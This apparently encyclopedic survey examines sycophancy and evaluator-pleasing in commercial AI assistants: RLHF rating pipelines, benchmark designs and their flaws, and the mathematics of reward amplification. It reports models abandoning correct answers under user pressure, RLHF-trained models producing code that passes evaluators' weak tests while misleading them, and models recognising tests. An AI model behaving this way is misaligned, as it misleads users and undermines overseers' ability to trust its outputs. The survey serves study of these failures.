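# Sycophancy and evaluator-pleasing behaviour in commercial AI systems

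## Who judges a commercial AI system, and what it means to please the judge

Sycophancy in AI is a system's tendency to shift its answers further towards what the user believes or wants to hear than the evidence warrants. Most research on it concerns chat assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sycophancy is one form of evaluator-pleasing, in which a system scores better with its evaluator than its performance on the task justifies. The evaluator may be a person paid to rate answers, a user, a voter on a public leaderboard, an organisation deciding on a purchase or an automated test. Few evaluators can check all of the work they judge.

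Suppose a user writes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, though it is white, and asks for a comment. An assistant could reply "I don't think that's right," or it could write a fluent paragraph that agrees and gives reasons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) scored such replies to 266 misconceptions with the scoring model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The agreeing paragraph scored higher than the curt correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions, including the yellow sun, the agreeing paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

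These paragraphs were unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed a model to write subtle falsehoods and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The percentages therefore show how well a false answer can do when it is written persuasively, but they are little evidence of how often an assistant would produce one unprompted. Crowd-workers, told not to look anything up, compared the same paragraphs with the explained corrections and mostly chose the corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

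### From training to sale

A vendor, the company that makes or sells the system, usually collects human judgements after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data.

The vendor uses preference data to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a given answer. Its score is a proxy measure, an easily observed quantity that stands in for the quality that matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never read most of the answers that shape the product at this stage. Ratings are also only one factor in deciding what to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*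 (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors the company considers when choosing reward signals.

Paid raters can check only what their time and knowledge allow. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A rater may well be highly educated, but not necessarily in the subject of the prompt. In December 2024 Google reportedly told an outsourcing firm that its contractors should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch). Earlier guidance was to skip a task if the rater lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters under time pressure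 may rely on superficial features, and that a compulsory rating from an unsure rater may not reflect any preference.

Automated tests are faster and more consistent, but they cover only what their designers thought to encode. *VerusEval* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool that checks programs against formal specifications. The specifications Verus accepted were better on almost every measure of quality, but fewer than half of them were proved equivalent to the reference version. A missing proof does not establish a fault, but a vendor that counted every acceptance as a success would overstate quality. Tests that rely on human labels also inherit the raters' limits. Most researchers collect one to five ratings per item, which is often too few to capture real disagreement, according to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*.

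Users also judge these systems, including through A/B tests, in which the vendor gives two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares their behaviour or ratings. OpenAI's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Random assignment lets the vendor conclude that users preferred one version, but not that it was the better one. For example, A/B results had looked favourable for the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as too sycophantic. Users know their own needs better than any rater does, but when they ask a factual question, it is often because they do not know the answer.

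Leaderboard voters are in a similar position. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by votes, visitors type their own prompt, read answers from two models and say which is better. They choose the question, so they may know something about it, but they aren't given a correct answer to check against.

The preference for agreeable answers varies with who is judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how often judges preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowd-workers, 8.6 among Arena voters and 1.5 among annotators from five countries who rated answers for a dataset about diverse values. Some of that agreement was deserved, since users are often right.

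The organisation buying the system typically judges it last and may run a pilot before signing. It can see demonstrations, staff reactions and a sample of outputs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical treatment, predicts that organisations will pay for expert checking where failure has serious consequences, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but will deploy the system without it where it costs more than the budget allows. Advice on corporate strategy is hard to judge because a bad recommendation may take years to become apparent, while quarterly figures and persuasive prose look like success.

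Even a diligent pilot test can easily miss errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a checker who examines 5 at random. The document passes if both false claims are among the 35 unexamined ones, which has a probability of (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%. A buyer who initially thought a flawless document and this flawed one equally likely should be only about 57% confident after a pass that the document is flawless. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one false claim, the checker would have to examine 27 of the 40.

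### Sycophancy and its neighbours

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophancy" to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to Athenians who used false accusations for personal advantage. Human flattery still suggests a motive, but AI sycophancy can occur without one. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement.

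Not all agreement is sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reserve the term for inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. In an exchange reproduced by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied only that this did not seem right and asked whether it was sure. Its next answer contained an apology and named India. This was sycophancy because the user had expressed doubt but given no evidence.

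If GPT-4 had named India at the start, to a user who had expressed no view, the mistake would have been an ordinary error rather than sycophancy. A practical way to tell the two apart is to remove the user's opinion from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Checking whether the answer is true is not enough, because an assistant that agrees with whatever it is told will sometimes agree with a fact. GPT-4 would have been justified in switching from India to China if the user had produced official harvest figures.

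Courtesy changes the tone of an answer but not its content, as in "India is a sensible guess, but the answer is China." Praise is harder to classify. Anthropic's classifier for sycophancy, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, looks at whether praise is "proportional to the merit of ideas", which allows for earned compliments. Deliberate deception requires someone who intends to create a false belief. A grain trader who instructs a chatbot to name India to every customer, whatever the customer thinks, is deceiving people, but the chatbot's answer has nothing to do with pleasing them.

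Evaluator-pleasing also includes cases where there is no user belief to agree with and no one is flattered. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes programs that were partly wrong but passed every test their human evaluators wrote. After training, the programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. All of this raised the evaluators' approval.

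### A taxonomy, and what experts dispute

Because researchers have applied the word "sycophancy" to so many behaviours, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* to classify these behaviours. They distinguish responses to the user's position (a claim, opinion or value) from responses to the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). They also distinguish explicit behaviour, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit behaviour, which works through framing, omission or tone. The table shows the number of papers in each cell, and one paper can fall into several cells.

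| | Position: verifiable | Position: subjective | Person: traits | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Abandons a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Endorses the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Praises the user's character, ability or work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) |
| **Implicit** | Continues without correcting a flawed premise (11) | Selects or frames evidence to suit the user's leaning (16) | Defers, or quietly lowers its standards (1) | Puts comfort first and avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

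Researchers have most studied the kinds of sycophancy that are easiest to score. With an answer key, they can count how often a model gives up a correct answer. Counting the criticisms a model left out of its comments on a business plan is much harder, though the omission may harm a user who acts on the plan.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of all 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. That figure should be discounted somewhat, since people who publish on a problem are likely to think it matters, and 84% of the respondents worked in academia. Their disagreement about which behaviours are sycophantic is more informative. Each expert rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The ratings averaged across all the experts had a reliability of 0.96, where 1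 is perfect, but a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18.

The experts agreed most about deference to a user's opinions. Explicit and implicit forms got nearly the same average ratings, 1.13 and 1.20, and the highest-rated item of all was switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user objects. They disagreed more about behaviour directed at the person. Explicit forms averaged 1.15, with unwarranted praise at 1.74, while implicit forms averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Some experts consider an assistant sycophantic if it withholds criticism to spare someone's feelings, while others consider it tactful.

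The dispute affects both model rankings and proposed legislation. Benchmarks that test different behaviours can rank the same models in opposite orders. California's SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots for children, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on the user's autonomy, decision making or choice. Ye and colleagues found similar language in AB 2392, a California bill on how public colleges buy generative AI. A college buying under such a rule would have to work out which behaviours impair a student's autonomy, because the definition doesn't list any.

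### When approval and quality come apart

Approval can diverge from task quality wherever quality is hard to check. Wen and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator working under a time limit considers it correct, and how much reward it receives in training. Training directly raises the reward, in the hope that correctness and evaluator approval will rise too.

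"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports experiments in which evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, their approval of the model's answers rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely improved. In programming, the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this reward after watching their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures should not be applied to current products.

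Repeated use does not necessarily make people better judges of an assistant either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that had a record of being always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

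A judge may also have good reason not to check the work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models checking as worthwhile when g × Δq is at least c, where g is the evaluator's ability to tell good work from bad, Δq is the difference in quality and c is the cost of checking. If a reviewer can recover half of a difference worth $1,000, checking is worthwhile only if it costs $500 or less. Below the threshold, rational evaluators stop checking and pay every producer for average quality, so the better producer earns nothing extra for the additional work. The model concerns human work competing with AI output, but the same reasoning would apply to two AI vendors when one spends more on accuracy that its customers cannot see.

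However, real evaluators rarely treat all unchecked work alike. They still choose based on what they can see, which may be fluency, confidence or agreement with their own views. The damage this does varies. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers mostly picked the true answer even though they couldn't look anything up, and the annotators from five countries showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

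## How sycophancy is measured

Most tests of sycophancy change something about the user that should not affect the answer, such as a stated opinion, and record whether the answer changes. Tests differ in what they change and what they count as the right response, so the same model can appear sycophantic in one test but not in another.

### Adding the user's opinion

The simplest design puts the same question to a model with and without the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues used it in SycophancyEval, the 2023 test set in which several of the designs below originate. In each prompt, the user suggested a right or wrong answer but said they were unsure. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%, and Meta's Llama 2 was the worst affected. In another version, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The researchers used only poems that each assistant could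 attribute correctly when asked, and counted the replies that repeated the wrong name without giving the right one.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary between runs, so one neutral answer is a poor baseline. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that puts each question in three neutral phrasings, samples five answers to each, and keeps the question only if every phrasing produces the same answer at least four times out of five. One question concerns a person who does not tip when collecting food. Asked neutrally whether this person was in the wrong, the model answered no in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it answered yes in 4 of 5. However, the filter discards questions on which the model wavers, where the user's opinion may affect its answers most.

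Some tests have no neutral version of the prompt for comparison. The single-turn trials in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study, count a wrong answer as sycophantic if it matches the user's false claim, so the count could include mistakes the model would have made anyway. In a related design, the prompt describes the user, for example as a 38-year-old PhD candidate, instead of stating an opinion. Batzner and colleagues warn that this may confuse sycophancy with personalisation. A doctoral student and a child should probably get different explanations of the same fact.

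### Objecting to an answer

In some tests, the user objects after the model has answered. Sharma and colleagues asked the model for a final answer after each objection. They counted unwarranted apologies separately from changed answers, which matters because a model can apologise and still keep its answer. Claude 1.3, the most extreme case, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 160 right. The user objects to every answer. The model then abandons 40 correct answers and repairs 20 wrong ones, leaving 140 correct, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. It has changed 60 of its 200 answers, a "flip rate" of 30%. Two other models with the same starting accuracy and the same flip rate could end up in quite different places:

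| | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Flip rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 30% | 70% |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 30% | 80% |
| Model C | 20 | 40 | 30% | 90% |

Two rates, each with its own denominator, are more informative than a single combined rate. Model A abandoned 40 of its 160 correct answers (25%) and corrected 20 of its 40 wrong ones (50%).

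These rates still do not show how much of the change the objection caused. Suppose the researchers ask model A to answer again without expressing any doubt, and it changes 24 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 12 wrong ones. Accuracy would then fall to 74% without any pressure. Of the ten points lost after the objection, six would reflect the model's instability and only four the user's disagreement. The test therefore needs a neutral re-ask as a control. This control is imperfect because a request to answer again may itself suggest that something was wrong, so it would also help to ask the question in a new conversation.

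Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, call a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive and the reverse regressive. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro on mathematical and medical questions, counted both kinds of change as sycophancy, and reported a combined rate of 58.19%. They do not describe asking the questions again in neutral terms.

Later papers do not always keep to these definitions. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with incorrect rebuttals, which is a mistake, since a progressive change ends at the correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows Fanous and colleagues' definitions. In its version of the test, a language model writes the user's objection, which argues for an invented wrong answer if the first answer was right and for the correct answer if it was wrong. The supporting argument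 is fabricated in both cases. Progressive changes are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that accepts the correct answer after reading a fabricated argument may be too trusting, or it may have recognised the answer as correct once it appeared in the prompt.

Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. A model that never changes its answers would do badly on this measure, though it would have a perfect regressive rate.

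The wording of an objection can affect measured sycophancy as much as the choice of model. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval's finding that objections raised before the model answers cause more sycophancy than those raised afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics). They found that, in the two mildest of SycEval's four types of objection, the early version named an alternative answer while the late version only expressed doubt. When they added a named answer to the late version, the model adopted the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. With a named answer in both versions, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

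The audit also found that results depended on the placement of a formatting instruction included only to make automatic grading easier. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised the rate of abandoned answers by 19.0 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 7.8 in another, on the same 36 questions. All the models in the audit were small and open-weight, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial systems. But SycEval used the same templates on commercial models, so its comparison of early and late objections has the same flaw.

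Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 answers for each question and condition. If a model gives in on 20% of attempts, its most likely response is still not to give in, so a test that uses only that response will detect no sycophancy.

### Feedback on the user's own work

To measure sycophancy in feedback, Sharma and colleagues first asked assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems without saying what the user thought of them. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user said they liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones.

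The score is the difference between the favourable and unfavourable versions in the percentage of texts that received more positive comments. For example, if comments became more positive for 85% of texts when the user liked them and for 15% when the user disliked them, the score would be 70 points. The text is the same each time, so a large difference is hard to justify. All five assistants gave more positive comments when the user said they liked or had written the text.

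This design misses uniform flattery. An assistant that calls every poem a masterpiece, whoever wrote it, would score zero. Detecting that requires an independent judgement of the poem. The positivity score also combines tone with substance. An assistant might list the same faults to an author and to a stranger but phrase them more gently for the author, which many people would consider good manners.

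### Comparing models with people

Questions about relationships or personal conduct usually have no answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses human answers as the baseline. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's desired self-image.

An AI judge marks each response as showing or not showing a behaviour, and the score is the model's rate minus the human rate on the same prompts. Zero therefore means that the model affirms people as often as other people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models averaged as follows:

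| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These gaps are large, but it isn't clear that models should respond the way people answering strangers online do. The researchers call crowdsourced judgements a pragmatic baseline and leave open how a model should behave. They ran a stronger test on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. On 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models showed the three behaviours on average 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters.

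The scoring counts emotional acknowledgement as sycophancy even where it might be appropriate. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object to this in *FIGS*, giving the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. A good reply would correct the belief and sympathise about the humiliation, but a benchmark that penalises sympathy would favour a colder reply. Their own benchmark scores correction and sympathy separately.

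ELEPHANT also tested whether a model was siding with the user or applying different moral standards from Reddit's. It used 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the poster not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not clear both parties. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of cases, with a range from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini-1.5-Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. These results are from March to September 2025.

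I find this the most convincing of the tests without an answer key, though it's not airtight.

Each telling leaves out some facts, so a model that sees only one telling at a time could reasonably excuse the narrator both times. On the other hand, the count includes only explicit verdicts of "not at fault", so it misses replies that side with the user more subtly.

### Why Gemini came first in one ranking and last in another

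Gemini was the most sycophantic of the three models in SycEval and the least sycophantic of the 11 in ELEPHANT. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model high in one type of sycophancy is not necessarily high in others. They may well be right, but these two rankings are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear to be.

Much of the conflict between the two benchmarks comes from SycEval's combined total, which counts both progressive changes, from wrong answers to right ones, and regressive changes, from right to wrong. Gemini-1.5-Pro's total was 62.47%, of which 53.22 points were progressive. Its regressive rate, 9.25%, was the lowest of the three models, so Gemini would have come out best in both benchmarks if Fanous and colleagues had ranked the models by how often they abandoned correct answers. The percentages are also shares of all scored rebuttals, so a model that starts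 with more wrong answers has more opportunities for progressive changes, which raise its total.

SycEval tested Gemini-1.5-Pro on factual disputes, while ELEPHANT tested Gemini-1.5-Flash on personal advice. Gemini's results also varied between measures within ELEPHANT. It accepted the framing of Reddit posters who had been blamed 21 percentage points less often than people did, but on general requests for advice it validated users 52 points more often than people did, slightly above the average for all models.

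### A Bayesian baseline

A user's opinion can be evidence, but none of the designs so far treats it that way. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the reasonable part of a model's response from the sycophantic part. It asked models for probabilities on three kinds of uncertain question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would find it acceptable.

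The model first estimates how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X that follows from these estimates:

P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates, before taking the evidence into account, a 50% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It rates the evidence 60% likely if there is a deal and 30% likely if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or about 67%. The researchers compare this figure with the probability the model states directly in three conditions: when nobody offers an opinion, when a named third party predicts a deal, and when the user predicts a deal.

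If a model puts the probability at 70% after a third party's prediction and 80% after the same prediction from the user, the extra ten points come from who made the prediction. Atwell and colleagues measure this shift in log odds, which gives ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.54. They also measure how far the model has moved from its own Bayesian answer. If that answer is 67% in this example, the error grows from 3 to 13 points.

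The user's opinion had a larger effect than a third party's in all six off-the-shelf models for which the researchers reported shifts. When the models stated a probability directly, the shift ranged from 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.163 for the smallest Llama model. Those shifts would move a probability of 50% to about 52% and 76%, respectively. When a model had responded too weakly to the evidence, sycophancy often brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, which the researchers describe as right for the wrong reason.

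BASIL doesn't need an answer key, but it tests only consistency, so a model with absurd initial estimates can pass. The Bayesian answer is also calculated from E alone, so the error measure gives no weight to the user's opinion, even when the user might know something. Only the comparison with a third party allows for that. The results also depend on how the researchers ask for a probability. With no opinion in the prompt, the average error was 0.430 when they asked models how many times out of ten they would predict X, and 0.306 when they asked for a percentage.

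### When following the user is reasonable

Researchers disagree about what sycophancy is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that researchers have put too much emphasis on the user's approval. They say that models revise answers in response to all kinds of information in the prompt, and that factual sycophancy occurs when this generally useful process gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

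One study tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It added a claim for a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. It made little difference whether the model expected the user to see its reply or only a private grader, which is hard to explain if the model is adjusting its reply to win the user's approval.

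Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as BASIL had also found. The private-grader result also doesn't show how this habit arose, since training that rewards agreement could produce a model that defers to users whether or not it is being observed.

Reducing sycophancy may make models stubborn. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and the other half were false. Opus 5's 27% therefore means it rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5's 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the false ones, so neither model distinguished well between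 the two.

Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. In open-weight models, the researchers also identified a tiny group of weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

FIGS gives some reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. In some of its scenarios, the user presents real evidence, such as a verified message in which a colleague admits to sabotage. All eight models updated every time, even when instructed to put accuracy first. The kind of evidence may explain the difference, since a verified confession supports a conclusion better than a line describing a source as reliable. But because every model passed, these scenarios can't show which ones are close to failing.

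### AI judges

Exact matching can score multiple-choice answers, but free text has to be judged, and most benchmarks use another language model to do this. Researchers usually check the model's judgments against a small number of human labels. Fanous and colleagues used 40 labels, while Cheng and colleagues used 450 and found that their GPT-4o judge matched the majority of three experts at least 83% of the time on every behaviour.

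A judge that is 83% accurate can still distort results. Suppose it mislabels 17% of sycophantic responses and 17% of the others. A model that is sycophantic in 10% of its responses would then appear to be so in about 24%, and one that is sycophantic in 80% would appear to be so in about 70%. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 70 points to 46. Errors that depend on a model's style could change the order too. Cheng and colleagues got similar scores with other judges, which suggests that the choice of judge matters little, though different judges may share the same errors.

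Human labels are uncertain. Pulipaka and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For sycophancy, their judge scored 0.75 on the validation examples, where people agreed with one another at only 0.60. The judge scored 0.63 on a separate test set.

A sycophancy scale can give consistent scores without being accurate. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that four AI judges applied a six-item sycophancy scale with an internal consistency above 0.99 out of 1. The six items rose and fell together, but this could happen even if the judges misunderstood sycophancy in the same way on every item. Batzner and colleagues (2025) pointed out that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. They suggested calling the results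 "agreeableness bias" unless a study had measured this perception.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report released with the model in June 2026, the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appeared to be largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

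This problem has already affected Anthropic's tests of behaviour other than sycophancy. In a passage that Willison quoted in October 2025, the company declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model's responses had often described them as tests.

Sycophancy tests may also be easy to recognise, since few real users follow a multiple-choice question with a scripted objection. Indirect evidence suggests that the setting matters. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that models gave in significantly more often when an objection came as conversation than when the prompt presented it as an evaluation task. Tests that look like tests may therefore understate sycophancy in ordinary use. The finding does not establish that the models recognised they were being tested, because the two prompts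 also asked them to do different things.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that ELEPHANT results also differ between chat products and the APIs that researchers normally use. A benchmark run through an API may therefore measure sycophancy inaccurately for the products that most people use.

### Scores from 2026

The most detailed recent scores come from FIGS, published in September 2026. A language model plays a user who presses a point over five messages, adapting to each reply, and an AI judge scores the whole conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4. Any score of 2 or more is a failure. With an ordinary system prompt, the failure rates for sycophancy included:

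| Model | Sycophancy failures, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% |

About a third of the failures were severe, with a score of 3 or 4. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also built two candidate scenarios for each slot and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which makes the test harder for every model and probably hardest for DeepSeek. The results therefore don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use.

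In these conversations, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a one-question test can miss most of them. The most common failure was giving way to insistence without new evidence, which happened in a third of the sycophancy scenarios on average.

Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate but was by far the coldest model. It ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about themselves in 26.4% of the scenarios that tested for this, compared with at most 5.5% for each of the other seven models. A benchmark that scores only sycophancy can miss an increase in coldness. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its coldness rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

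Anthropic reported a milder version of the same pattern in June 2026. It said sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. Four months later, Shapira and colleagues published their finding that Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time. Both findings can be true because a model can improve on its predecessor across a vendor's tests and still defer heavily on multiple-choice questions.

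The October 2026 rankings in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* differ again. AI judges rated replies about conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic says Sonnet 5 improved on, was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high sycophancy scores. Grok ranked first in FIGS, but that was a different version of the model and a different test, so it is unclear which of these explains its poor result here.

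## How training on human ratings produces agreement

Training on human ratings can increase sycophancy in two stages. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly, and training the AI system to earn high scores from that reward model then makes agreeing answers more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when each stage occurs. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, for example that unused muscle turns into fat, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

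### How raters tilt the reward

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which links raters' choices to differences in reward. If P is the probability that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

where r₁ is the reward for the agreeing answer and r₀ the reward for the correction. Equal rewards give a P of 50%, and one extra unit for agreement gives about 73%. Reward learning works backwards from choices to rewards. If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about one unit higher.

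Shapira and his co-authors measure the raters' bias as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

over pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. Both answers come from the base model, which here means the model before preference training. When the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when agreement wins a majority of votes, because B averages log odds rather than votes. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are such crude flattery that they each win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

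Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the theorem guarantees a tilt towards agreement only if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions of P, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.56. Raters who chose the agreeing answer 64% of the time in every pair would just reach it. A smaller bias could still tilt the reward towards agreement.

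Raters might favour agreement with a false belief because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief. If shared belief matters much, a reward model trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than one trained on independent raters' judgements. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### How optimisation amplifies the tilt

RLHF tries to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. The parameter β sets the optimisation pressure, and a higher β allows the model to move further. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

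π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the base model's probability and r is the reward. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. The formula implies that

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it covaries positively with exp(βr) under the base model.

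Suppose the base model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement always earns one extra unit of reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers, relative to corrections, by e, or about 2.72. The agreement rate becomes (0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or about 54%. At β = 2 the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and the rate is 76%. The same reward has very different effects on models that start from other rates:

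| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

Training increases agreement less when a model confidently knows the correct answer, because the model produces few agreeing answers to reinforce. If p is the base model's agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, the agreement rate changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 30% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. It is also small when p is close to 100%, but in that case the model already agrees almost every time.

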